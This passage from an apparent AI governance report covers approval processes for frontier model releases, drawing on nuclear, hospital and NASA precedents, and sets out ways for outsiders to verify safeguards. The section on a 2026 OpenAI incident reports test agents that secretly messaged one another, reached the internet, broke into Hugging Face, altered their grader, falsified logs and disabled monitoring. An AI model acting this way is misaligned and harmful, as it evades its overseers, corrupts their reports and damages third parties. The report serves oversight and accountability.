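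Sagan's next reason is diluted responsibility. Unlike the engines on a plane, reviewers know about each other and may rely on each other. There is useful evidence on this from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers, 29% fewer than the 2.98 with one. If the second nurse had independently caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

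The wider evidence is inconclusive. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review could not establish that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not measured whether the second check was independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that some checks are "primed", as when one nurse reads out a dose and the other agrees, and that a completed form does not show whether a check was primed or independent. Similarly, three signatures on a release form do not show whether each approver assessed the release independently.

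Sagan also expects people to take greater risks when they feel protected. His example is the child-resistant cap on aspirin bottles, which led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. A product team might similarly propose a riskier launch because it trusts the safety reviewers to catch anything serious.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that these effects are real but that nobody knew how strong they were. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn changed the model so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and the force's overall effectiveness no longer fell to zero. With a reduction of 5%, it rose to almost 100%.

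Adding people can also make each of them more reliable. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who expects to be the only objector may keep quiet, but may speak up if a colleague is likely to agree.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. When some of the new guards were infiltrators, security rose at first but fell before it reached the target, and shirking made this worse. Greater risk-taking alone did not cause a fall but left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. In the model, managers kept hiring without increasing their capacity to supervise, so the result is mainly a warning against adding people faster than anyone can vet them.

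Sagan shows that adding people can backfire but doesn't show that it usually does. Bunn's solution was to measure the effect in mock attacks. A developer could measure it by hiding serious faults in practice reports and recording how many reviewers find each fault and how often they all miss one.

### When any one person can release

Few companies would deliberately let any one of several people release a model, but they can end up doing so if several executives can each launch a product or if a partner has its own copy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this arrangement produces bad decisions even when everyone means well.

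In their model, *N* people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if its true value, *V*, is positive. Nobody knows *V*. Each person makes an estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. The chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that a person's error is below *x*. Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone then has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

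In this model, the group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. This happens even though nobody is selfish and the average estimate is correct. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India fits the pattern, because the company keener on the test went ahead.

A majority vote largely solves the problem. In the example with five people, it cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58% to about 3%. If a vote is impractical, each person can demand a higher estimated value before acting, with a higher threshold in larger groups. Letting one person decide also works, even if the group chooses that person by an irrelevant trait such as height. This removes the bias towards action, which gives some support to the view that one executive should decide, but it doesn't remove that person's own errors.

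Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an action was a mistake may never have acquired the means to take it, so a vote among those who can act may favour action. A vote within the team that built a model could have the same bias.

The reverse problem arises when every member of a group has a veto. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. This is the weakness of unanimity shown in the first table.

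An important objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra unilateral action useful. The objection is strongest for warnings and weakest for publishing a model's weights. A company can require broad agreement before a release and still let any employee raise an alarm.

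### Two keys for a nuclear missile

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is probably the most famous use of a second approver. It is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). In the control centre of a Minuteman missile, two officers compare a launch order with a sealed code, kept in a two-lock safe that neither can open alone. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control centre has to do the same.

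Both members of a two-person team must have passed a reliability programme, know the task, and be able to spot each other's mistakes. The U.S. Air Force also keeps the total number of people to the minimum the work requires, which is consistent with Sagan's warning. The two-person rule does not apply when an emergency threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon.

The lessons from nuclear launch controls apply well to operations such as copying weights, where multi-party authorisation serves the same purpose, but poorly to the decision to release. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures to prevent a launch "except when directed by competent authority". Launch officers check whether an order is genuine but not whether it is wise, and the president can give the order alone. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering in 1975 after he asked,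 while training to launch missiles, how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

Two officers who check a code properly should agree, because the code either matches or it does not, but two reviewers of an AI model may both do excellent work and still disagree about an ambiguous test.

### Launch decisions at NASA

NASA is a closer comparison, because its experts had to judge uncertain evidence before a deadline. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, forecasters expected unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. The company's managers at first supported postponing the launch.

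A NASA official then reminded them that each critical joint had a second O-ring as a backup. All four of Thiokol's senior managers changed their minds and voted to launch. The cold affected both rings, hot gas escaped, and the seven astronauts died. The four managers had all relied on the same mistaken assumption. The NASA officials who gave the final approval had not heard about the engineers' objection, so adding more of them would not have helped.

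In the extracts on Farnam Street, Sagan attributes the Challenger accident to greater risk-taking, because the backup ring made people willing to launch in worse conditions. The official investigation put more weight on pressure to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept risky operations unless somebody could prove them extremely unsafe, and that the engineers lacked the data to do so. These explanations are compatible, and an AI developer could easily face all three problems at once.

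After the accident NASA created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. In January 2003 foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money, and that managers had expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. They recommended a technical authority with its own funding.

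Rosenbacke and colleagues describe NASA's standard for software whose failure could kill astronauts. A separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software. The Columbia investigation shows why the separate budget matters, since a safety office that reports to top management may still depend for money on the programme it is supposed to question.

The independent reviewers had no veto. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" before a shuttle flight because they were still concerned about foam. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight succeeded, though one success cannot show that the risk was acceptable. A single refusal can hold a rocket during the final countdown, but two refusals at this earlier review did not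 stop the flight. Griffin did know about the objections, and everyone knew that he had overruled them.

Launching a shuttle differs from releasing an AI model in important ways. A shuttle flight lasted a week or two, whereas people may find dangerous uses for a model months after its release. Unlike the astronauts, most of the people a model could harm have not agreed to take the risk. The lesson about the burden of proof carries over best, because a reviewer who has to prove that a model is dangerous will usually not have the data in time.

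### What makes another approver useful

An additional approver is most useful when they have different evidence from the others. Airliners sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, because one fault is unlikely to affect all three. For a release, one reviewer could study the company's test results, another could spend several days using the model, and a third could talk to outside testers. Downer cautions that deliberately different designs fail together less often than identical ones, but still more often than they would if their failures were fully independent.

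Approvers also need different bosses. OpenAI's leadership appoints every member of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so doubling the group's size would probably help much less than adding one person whom leadership cannot dismiss. Approvers need different sources of funding too, as NASA found.

Each approver should write down a judgement and the reasons for it before hearing what the others think. This makes it harder to sign without reading, and it records disagreements that might go unstated in a meeting. The approvers can then compare notes, since one may know something the others have missed. Rosenbacke and colleagues want anyone who overrides a warning to answer it in writing. They cite an aviation reform that followed the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977. A junior officer had doubted the captain's decision but not insisted, and captains must now answer such doubts.

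The company has to agree beforehand what happens if approvers disagree or are away. If each of three approvers is unavailable 10% of the time, all three are available on only 73% of days. Giving each a trained deputy with the same availability means all three roles are covered on 97% of days. Without such an arrangement, the company will be tempted to count an absent approver's silence as approval.

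The outcome of a deadlock should depend on the action. An irreversible step such as publishing weights should wait until every approver has agreed. For a small update to a hosted model, two approvals out of three are probably enough, so that one absent or very cautious reviewer can't hold up the work. A single approver should still be able to suspend a live model, but the others should review the suspension within a day or two and lift it if they find no good reason for it.

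Anthropic could use such a rule, because its policy does not cover disagreements between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. If the two disagree about a release, the company should wait, and either of them should be able to take the matter to the board.

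## Whether a decision at release comes too late

The approvers discussed so far mostly decide about releases. By that stage a company may have been training, testing and using a model for months, and some models never reach a release decision. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage in an incident that the company called a "warning shot". A veto over releases would never have applied to that model.

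### What OpenAI's staff noticed and decided

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack on Hugging Face took place during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to learn the full extent of what the models could do. Readers can trace the human decisions in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

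| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, where they find the message board in use. The on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5 July | After a shared internal service fails, responders discover that it has been compromised at administrator level. They take it offline and begin repairs. |
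| 6 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the software about the flaw. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face announces a break-in, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
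| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. It began two weeks after the on-call staff advised against stopping the run and four days after testing resumed. About a week later, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

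The advice of 27 June is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because the responders had traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test, where some suspicious activity is normal. But the test was supposed to keep the agents apart, and they were exchanging messages. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the staff on duty had little guidance.

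The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered more. The attack came from tests launched after the repairs, so stopping the June run would have achieved little if OpenAI had then restarted with the same repairs. The repairs closed the route the responders had found, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling the incident did not know about the message board or its significance. But one group of staff had seen it in May and another in June. A second or third approver would not have helped if they had all relied on the same incomplete account. OpenAI has not identified who approved the restart.

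The only known involvement of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) came after the attack. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by the committee. The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's normal safety governance, but it does not describe any SSC decisions. In September, Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had played any part in the events before the attack.

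The outside investigation does not fill this gap. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they mostly studied how the models behaved between 7 and 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope.

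OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says they "should have". The second wording is fairer because staff had noticed the problem twice before the service failed.

Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI already had software that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not applied it to these tests. The company believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff did receive one on 27 June.

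### The pause and the restart

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

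OpenAI set several conditions for resuming work. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and a single break-in was no longer supposed to open a route to the internet. The company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring for any use of tools by Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI also wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended.

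An outsider could in principle check whether a monitor was running, but it would be much harder to check whether the evidence about behaviour was good enough, because the announcement gave no standard for judging it.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. It announced the restart on 1 September, in the same post in which it declared Astra Critical. It said that the new requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI had not yet published the promised update to its framework, and Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising the safeguards for this level when it already needed them. As with the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did not say who decided to go ahead.

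Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a company gives itself enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. That is a good test, but only OpenAI has the information to apply it. The question came up again soon, when the company paused most training and evaluation of its capable models in September.

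### What the two frameworks cover before release

Two OpenAI documents could have applied to the research model: the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. The company wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
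|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Agents that substantially extend the frontier of capability | In some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Safeguards during development | Security controls at the High level; wider safeguards at the Critical level | Risk must be acceptable before OpenAI approves further development or internal use, where this applies |
| Rule on halting development | Yes, at the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | None |
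| Consequence of a violation | Corrective action by OpenAI | Possible penalties under California's SB 53 |

Neither document clearly covered the July tests. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but trained to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have had to decide whether this was a substantial advance, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the group did so. For models with High hacking ability, OpenAI's April 2025 framework also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that the model takes of its own accord, before "large-scale internal deployment". Wijk and colleagues report that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, but a company could easily argue that a test is not a deployment.

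The rules on AI self-improvement, the category most closely tied to internal use, have a similar weakness. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable engineering assistant would. At that level, the framework requires security controls but not safeguards against misaligned behaviour in internal use, which it does require for hacking. Stronger measures begin at the Critical level, where the model can fully automate AI research. By then it might already have done a great deal of work on its successor.

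The OpenAI framework written for regulators is narrower still, because it is about large-scale harm and mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. Its loss-of-control category includes a model that evades its developer's controls, which describes the incident well. But given the framework's scope, a company could treat a small escape during testing as an ordinary security problem, even though it is a useful warning of a larger escape.

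Not For Private Gain calls this second framework a watered-down version of the first. The comparison of penalties supports that criticism, because SB 53 does not enforce the document that contains OpenAI's firmer promises about internal models. OpenAI can fairly reply that a company should be free to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine. The better remedy is for the law to cover dangerous internal work.

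### Proposals for governing internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued before the incident that companies would first use their most capable models internally. The most profitable use for such a model may be to speed up AI research, which helps the company build the next model sooner and increases its lead. The company may then prefer to keep its best models to itself. If companies act on this incentive, a check at release will miss more and more of the most capable models.

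The paper focuses on two dangers. One is scheming, in which a model might secretly pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Such a model might also hide faults in the later models it helps to build. The other danger is the concentration of power, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also fear.

Stix and colleagues propose that experts test a model for scheming, as well as the company's controls, before staff may use the model. A written policy would then give full access to those who need it, such as security researchers, and little or none to others, such as sales staff. Two new bodies would enforce the rules. An internal deployment team would monitor use of the model, and an oversight board would make the final decisions. The board could be independent of the company or even part of a government agency, and it would share important safety information with the government.

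Other fields already have rules that apply before a product reaches the market. The paper cites laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and makers of new chemicals and pesticides, which face assessments and limits on access during research.

The proposals would have prevented only part of what went wrong at OpenAI. The agents misbehaved during training and testing, before the proposed board would have decided on internal use. The board would need test results to decide, but testing a model with its safeguards off can itself be dangerous. The first check therefore has to come before the test starts, when somebody should confirm that the model could not get out of the environment where it runs, even if it tried.

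The law offers limited help. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public release, and some explicitly included internal use. But wording that merely allows the broader reading creates no clear duty, and a regulator might have to argue for that reading after something had gone wrong. The power to withdraw a model from the market is also of little use if the model was never released. Even Just Security's proposal for a government power to pause models leaves out training and internal use.

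### The case for concentrating on release

Earlier checks can slow research badly. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. Axios reported that a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems in August. Safety research also needs access to capable models, so a general halt can delay the work that would make them safer. OpenAI tried to limit this delay by moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

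The evidence is also thinner before a model is finished. Its behaviour may change in the next week of training, so a committee that judged every intermediate version would spend much of its time on versions that training had already replaced. Nor could the company prove a model safe before testing it, because the proof would depend on the test results.

A popular product, meanwhile, reaches hundreds of millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it, whereas only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model. Companies also tend to protect released models better. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. On this view, a company with limited time should spend most of it on the release decision.

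These are good arguments against requiring a committee to approve every experiment, but weaker ones against checks on the most dangerous experiments. A security officer can judge whether a test environment is properly isolated without knowing how the finished model will behave, and can approve one environment for many tests. The number of users is also a poor measure of who could be harmed, since Hugging Face was not using the research model. If safeguards reduce an attack rate a hundredfold, a company that switches them off for a test needs stronger barriers around that test.

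A pause is usually cheap compared with a serious incident. If stopping a test for a day costs $200,000 and would prevent a break-in at another company that would cost $50 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of the break-in is above 0.4%. But the engineer on duty will face complaints about the idle computers the next morning, while the cost of a break-in would fall mainly on the other company. The engineer's employer therefore has to make stopping the expected choice.

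OpenAI has moved in this direction. For the most severe alerts, its responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this change, on 27 June, staff had apparently needed a reason to stop. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. According to OpenAI's own account, however, staff have to make the pause themselves, and in August the company was still building a system to end tests when nobody responds. This system would be valuable because it would work even if the person on call were asleep or, like Marcus, on a plane.

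### Which earlier decisions need an owner

OpenAI also plans to clarify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The table shows one way to assign the most important decisions. Each decision would belong to a named person with a deputy.

| Decision | Owner | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a dangerous test or training run with safeguards off | The research leader responsible for the run | A security officer who does not report to that leader |
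| Continue after a serious alert | The senior responder on duty | Any responder, alone; an automatic stop if nobody answers |
| Restart after a serious incident | The head of security | The head of safety, or the SSC or an equivalent committee |
| Start or greatly expand a frontier training run | The chief executive or a named executive | The SSC or an equivalent committee |
| Let a new model do AI research or maintain company systems | A named executive, on the advice of a body such as SAG | The head of safety, or the committee |

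People close to the work need to make the first two decisions. According to OpenAI's timeline, the attack on Hugging Face went from a first foothold to control over several systems in less than 13 hours. A board committee could not have met, read the evidence and voted in that time. It can require the company to have a stopping rule and ask for regular drills, but it should leave the immediate decision to the staff on duty.

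A restart is different because it can nearly always wait a few days. Its owner should have a written list of all related warnings, including any that staff dismissed. The owner should explain both what caused the problem and which flaw the company fixed. On 7 July, these requirements would have given the team that saw the messages in May a chance to speak up. If the owner could not explain why the agents were cooperating, testing should not have resumed.

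The committee should hear about a major training run before it begins. It should know what would make the company stop, and be able to delay the run if those conditions are inadequate. It does not need to approve the technical details. For internal use, a waiting period such as Anthropic's 14 days gives the owner time to look at the test results before the new model starts work on its successor, but the period is useful only if somebody can extend it.

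A company needs deputies so that a power to stop does not lapse when its holder leaves. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. Nothing public suggests that this contributed to the incident.

The person with this power also needs to be able to find everything that is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It found another version six days later and shut that down too.

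## How an outsider can check that the safeguards work

OpenAI's report of 23 July was probably sincere, but it was wrong, and nobody outside the company could have known that. A company can also sincerely but mistakenly believe that two people must approve every copy of its weights, or that its board can stop a release. To check such claims, an outsider needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the company believes.

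### Four kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A published rule | What the company has promised, and what a regulator might hold it to | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| A record of the rule in use | That people applied it at least once, and what happened | What the company left out of the record |
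| A test that an outsider watches | That the control worked that day against the methods tried | Whether it works on other days or against other methods |
| A control that a system enforces, with logs open to an outsider | That the control worked whenever someone used the system | Whether there is a way around the system |

xAI had a procedure for reviewing changes to Grok's prompt when somebody bypassed it, so reading the procedure would have told an outsider very little about the risk. A record is better, but the company chooses which records to show, and staff may write them afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want staff to write records beforehand, would let an independent supervisor read them in full and give the public a summary without the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely.

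This ranking of evidence is more reliable for claims about what a system allows than for claims about what people would dare to do. A log can prove that a committee's order blocks a release, but not that the committee would give the order before a launch worth billions of dollars. One real refusal is better evidence of that than many successful drills, so Kolter's testimony about two delayed models is valuable despite its missing details.

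Rosenbacke and colleagues require an answer to include an owner, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The owner has to be a person, because nobody can question a committee or a job title afterwards. The number has to be something another person could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged or how long the checking took.

A high number of stopped releases is hard to interpret, because it may mean that supervisors are alert or that work at earlier stages is poor. The paper recommends counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop them. This count could also mislead if staff began to propose things they expected to withdraw, so an outsider should read a few of the cases behind it.

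### Testing a claim about model weights

Suppose Dana's company has rebuilt its systems and claims that no single person can export a model's weights. It invites Ines, an outside tester, to check.

Ines first asks who might be able to export the model's weights. The company gives her the names of nine engineers who can request an export. She has the access system produce the list in front of her, then looks for people who could get the same result indirectly. Three administrators can change who approves requests, two people can restore backups of the weights to a server of their choice, and four can install a new version of the transfer program. Another account belongs to an automated program with no individual owner. The total is now 19 accounts, and she has not yet counted the staff of the cloud provider that owns the machines.

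Next, Ines examines the logs. The company handled 1,200 requests for access to weights in the past year, and she picks 150 at random. If 2% of the requests, or 24, had lacked a proper second approval, she would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if there had been only one improper request all year, her chance of finding it would be one in eight. Because the sample would probably miss a single theft, she also checks all 40 requests that sent weights outside the protected servers.

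An engineer who bypassed the approval system would have left no entry in its log, so Ines checks the network's record of outgoing data, which a different team keeps. She adds up the data sent to each destination, because a thief might have split the file into transfers too small to stand out. She then looks for an approval that explains each large total.

Then Ines watches people try to export a file on their own. The company prepares a file of random numbers that is the same size as real weights and protected the same way, and she chooses the engineer and the hour. The engineer tries to send the file with no approval, to approve the request himself, to approve it from a second account of his own, to reuse an expired permission, and to change the destination after colleagues have agreed. An administrator tries to reduce the number of required approvals to one. All six attempts fail. A backup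 operator then tries to restore the file to an outside server and succeeds, because the company built its backup system years before its approval system.

Ines finishes with a request that two colleagues have properly approved, and it goes through. Without this step, the six failures might only have meant that the test file could not be moved at all.

She also confirms that nobody can use emergency access to send weights outside the company, and checks whether each of last year's 11 uses was reviewed afterward, as the company's rules require. If three were not, staff may be using emergency access to avoid asking for a second signature.

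The company closes the backup route, and Ines repeats the test. She can now report that she examined 19 accounts, tried seven methods, and on 12 March found no way for one person to export the test file. This is weaker than the company's claim, because the list may be missing an account, somebody may know an eighth method, or an engineer may have copied the real weights before the controls existed. The test also does not cover two people who act together, or a chief executive who orders both of them to approve. Every change to the systems makes the result less reliable, so the company should repeat the test after major changes and at least once a year.

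### Testing a claim about a committee

Whether a committee can halt a release is partly a legal question, so Ines would start with the documents. She needs to know who sits on the committee, how many votes it takes to halt a release, and whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects.

At OpenAI, two documents that the public cannot read probably contain most of the answers: the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right, and a written consent of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the approval right to be consistent with practice before the October 2025 restructuring, so records of how the committee worked before then would also help. The committee's membership matters because only two of the nonprofit's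 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company's first year under the memorandum.

Ines would then compare the date the committee received the test results with the release date. If the results arrived on Thursday evening for a release on Friday morning, the committee could hardly have used its power. She would also ask for a drill in which the committee orders a halt an hour before a small update to a hosted model, without telling the release staff that it is a drill. Ines would record how long the order takes to reach them, then watch a release manager try to publish the update anyway. If the system blocks the update, the halt works without management's cooperation. If the order only triggers an email to the chief executive, the committee depends on the chief executive to enforce it.

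The drill would not show whether the members would halt an important model, or whether management would obey. Past cases are the only good evidence, especially any in which executives objected to the halt in writing and the company still delayed the release.

### Matching the model in use to the reviewed model

A reviewer may spend weeks testing a model and never learn whether the company later put the same one into service. Digital fingerprints, the short numbers that Dana's servers used to check a file, offer a way to find out:

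1. The reviewer calculates the fingerprint of the weights she tested, and of the instructions, filters and settings that went with them.
2. The company signs these fingerprints and enters them in a dated log.
3. When a machine loads the model for customers, a program on that machine calculates the fingerprints again.
4. An outsider sends the machine a new random number. A security component in the processor signs a statement containing that number, the model's fingerprints, and the fingerprint of the program that calculated them.
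5. The outsider verifies the signature, using a key that the processor's maker has published, and compares the fingerprints with those in the log.

Engineers call the signed statement hardware attestation. The random number stops the company from reusing an old statement after changing the model. The statement includes the program's fingerprint because a dishonest program could report the right number for the wrong file.

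The check should cover the instructions and filters because the same weights can behave very differently without them, as OpenAI found in ExploitGym. Companies also often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a different fingerprint and may behave slightly differently, so the reviewer should test the version that customers will get.

The log has to be append-only, so that nobody can quietly change or remove an old entry. If the company arranges the entries' fingerprints in a tree, where each fingerprint summarises the two below it, a single number at the top summarises the whole log. An outsider who saved Monday's top number can check on Friday that the company has only added entries since. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the company needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and it can keep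 the other entries secret. Outsiders should compare their top numbers from time to time, in case the company has shown them different logs.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require records of where software packages came from and to store its main security logs centrally. These measures protect a company against tampering, but outsiders learn nothing from them unless the company shares the results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer the public a way to check which model is answering.

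AI agents have made it more important who writes the logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in the July incident, agents under test altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An append-only log preserves false entries too, so a separate system that the agent cannot reach should record what the agent did.

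Matching fingerprints show that customers are using the model that was reviewed, but the reviewer may have missed a dangerous ability. A fingerprint also can't rule out other copies. It identifies only the file on the machine being checked, and an engineer could be running a second copy, with its filters off, on a machine that nobody checked. The method also relies on the processor's maker to guard its signing keys and on the hardware to resist attacks by someone with physical access to it.

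### What outside reviewers can see

The most developed public practice is METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. Anthropic selects the reviewers of its risk reports, but since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has had to approve its choices, which makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly reviewer.

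In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk from AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the results were little use for judging the overall risk because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It is a good sign that METR disagreed in public and that Anthropic kept working with it.

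However, the review came more than two months after the report. METR's review of the corresponding section of the August report (dated 5 November in METR's *Updates*) also came more than two months after that report. Reviews this late can improve the next report but cannot stop a release that relied on the last one. METR also examined an argument about risk, without testing who inside Anthropic could copy the weights or overrule a refusal.

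Some outsiders have tested controls directly. According to the same list, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done much the same at Anthropic in the spring. Both exercises covered only the monitoring of AI agents, one of the safeguards a company needs, but each found faults that the company had missed.

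Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to give evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun doing so. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says six METR staff have company computers, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

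OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower, as the table shows.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
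| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that are only for internal use |
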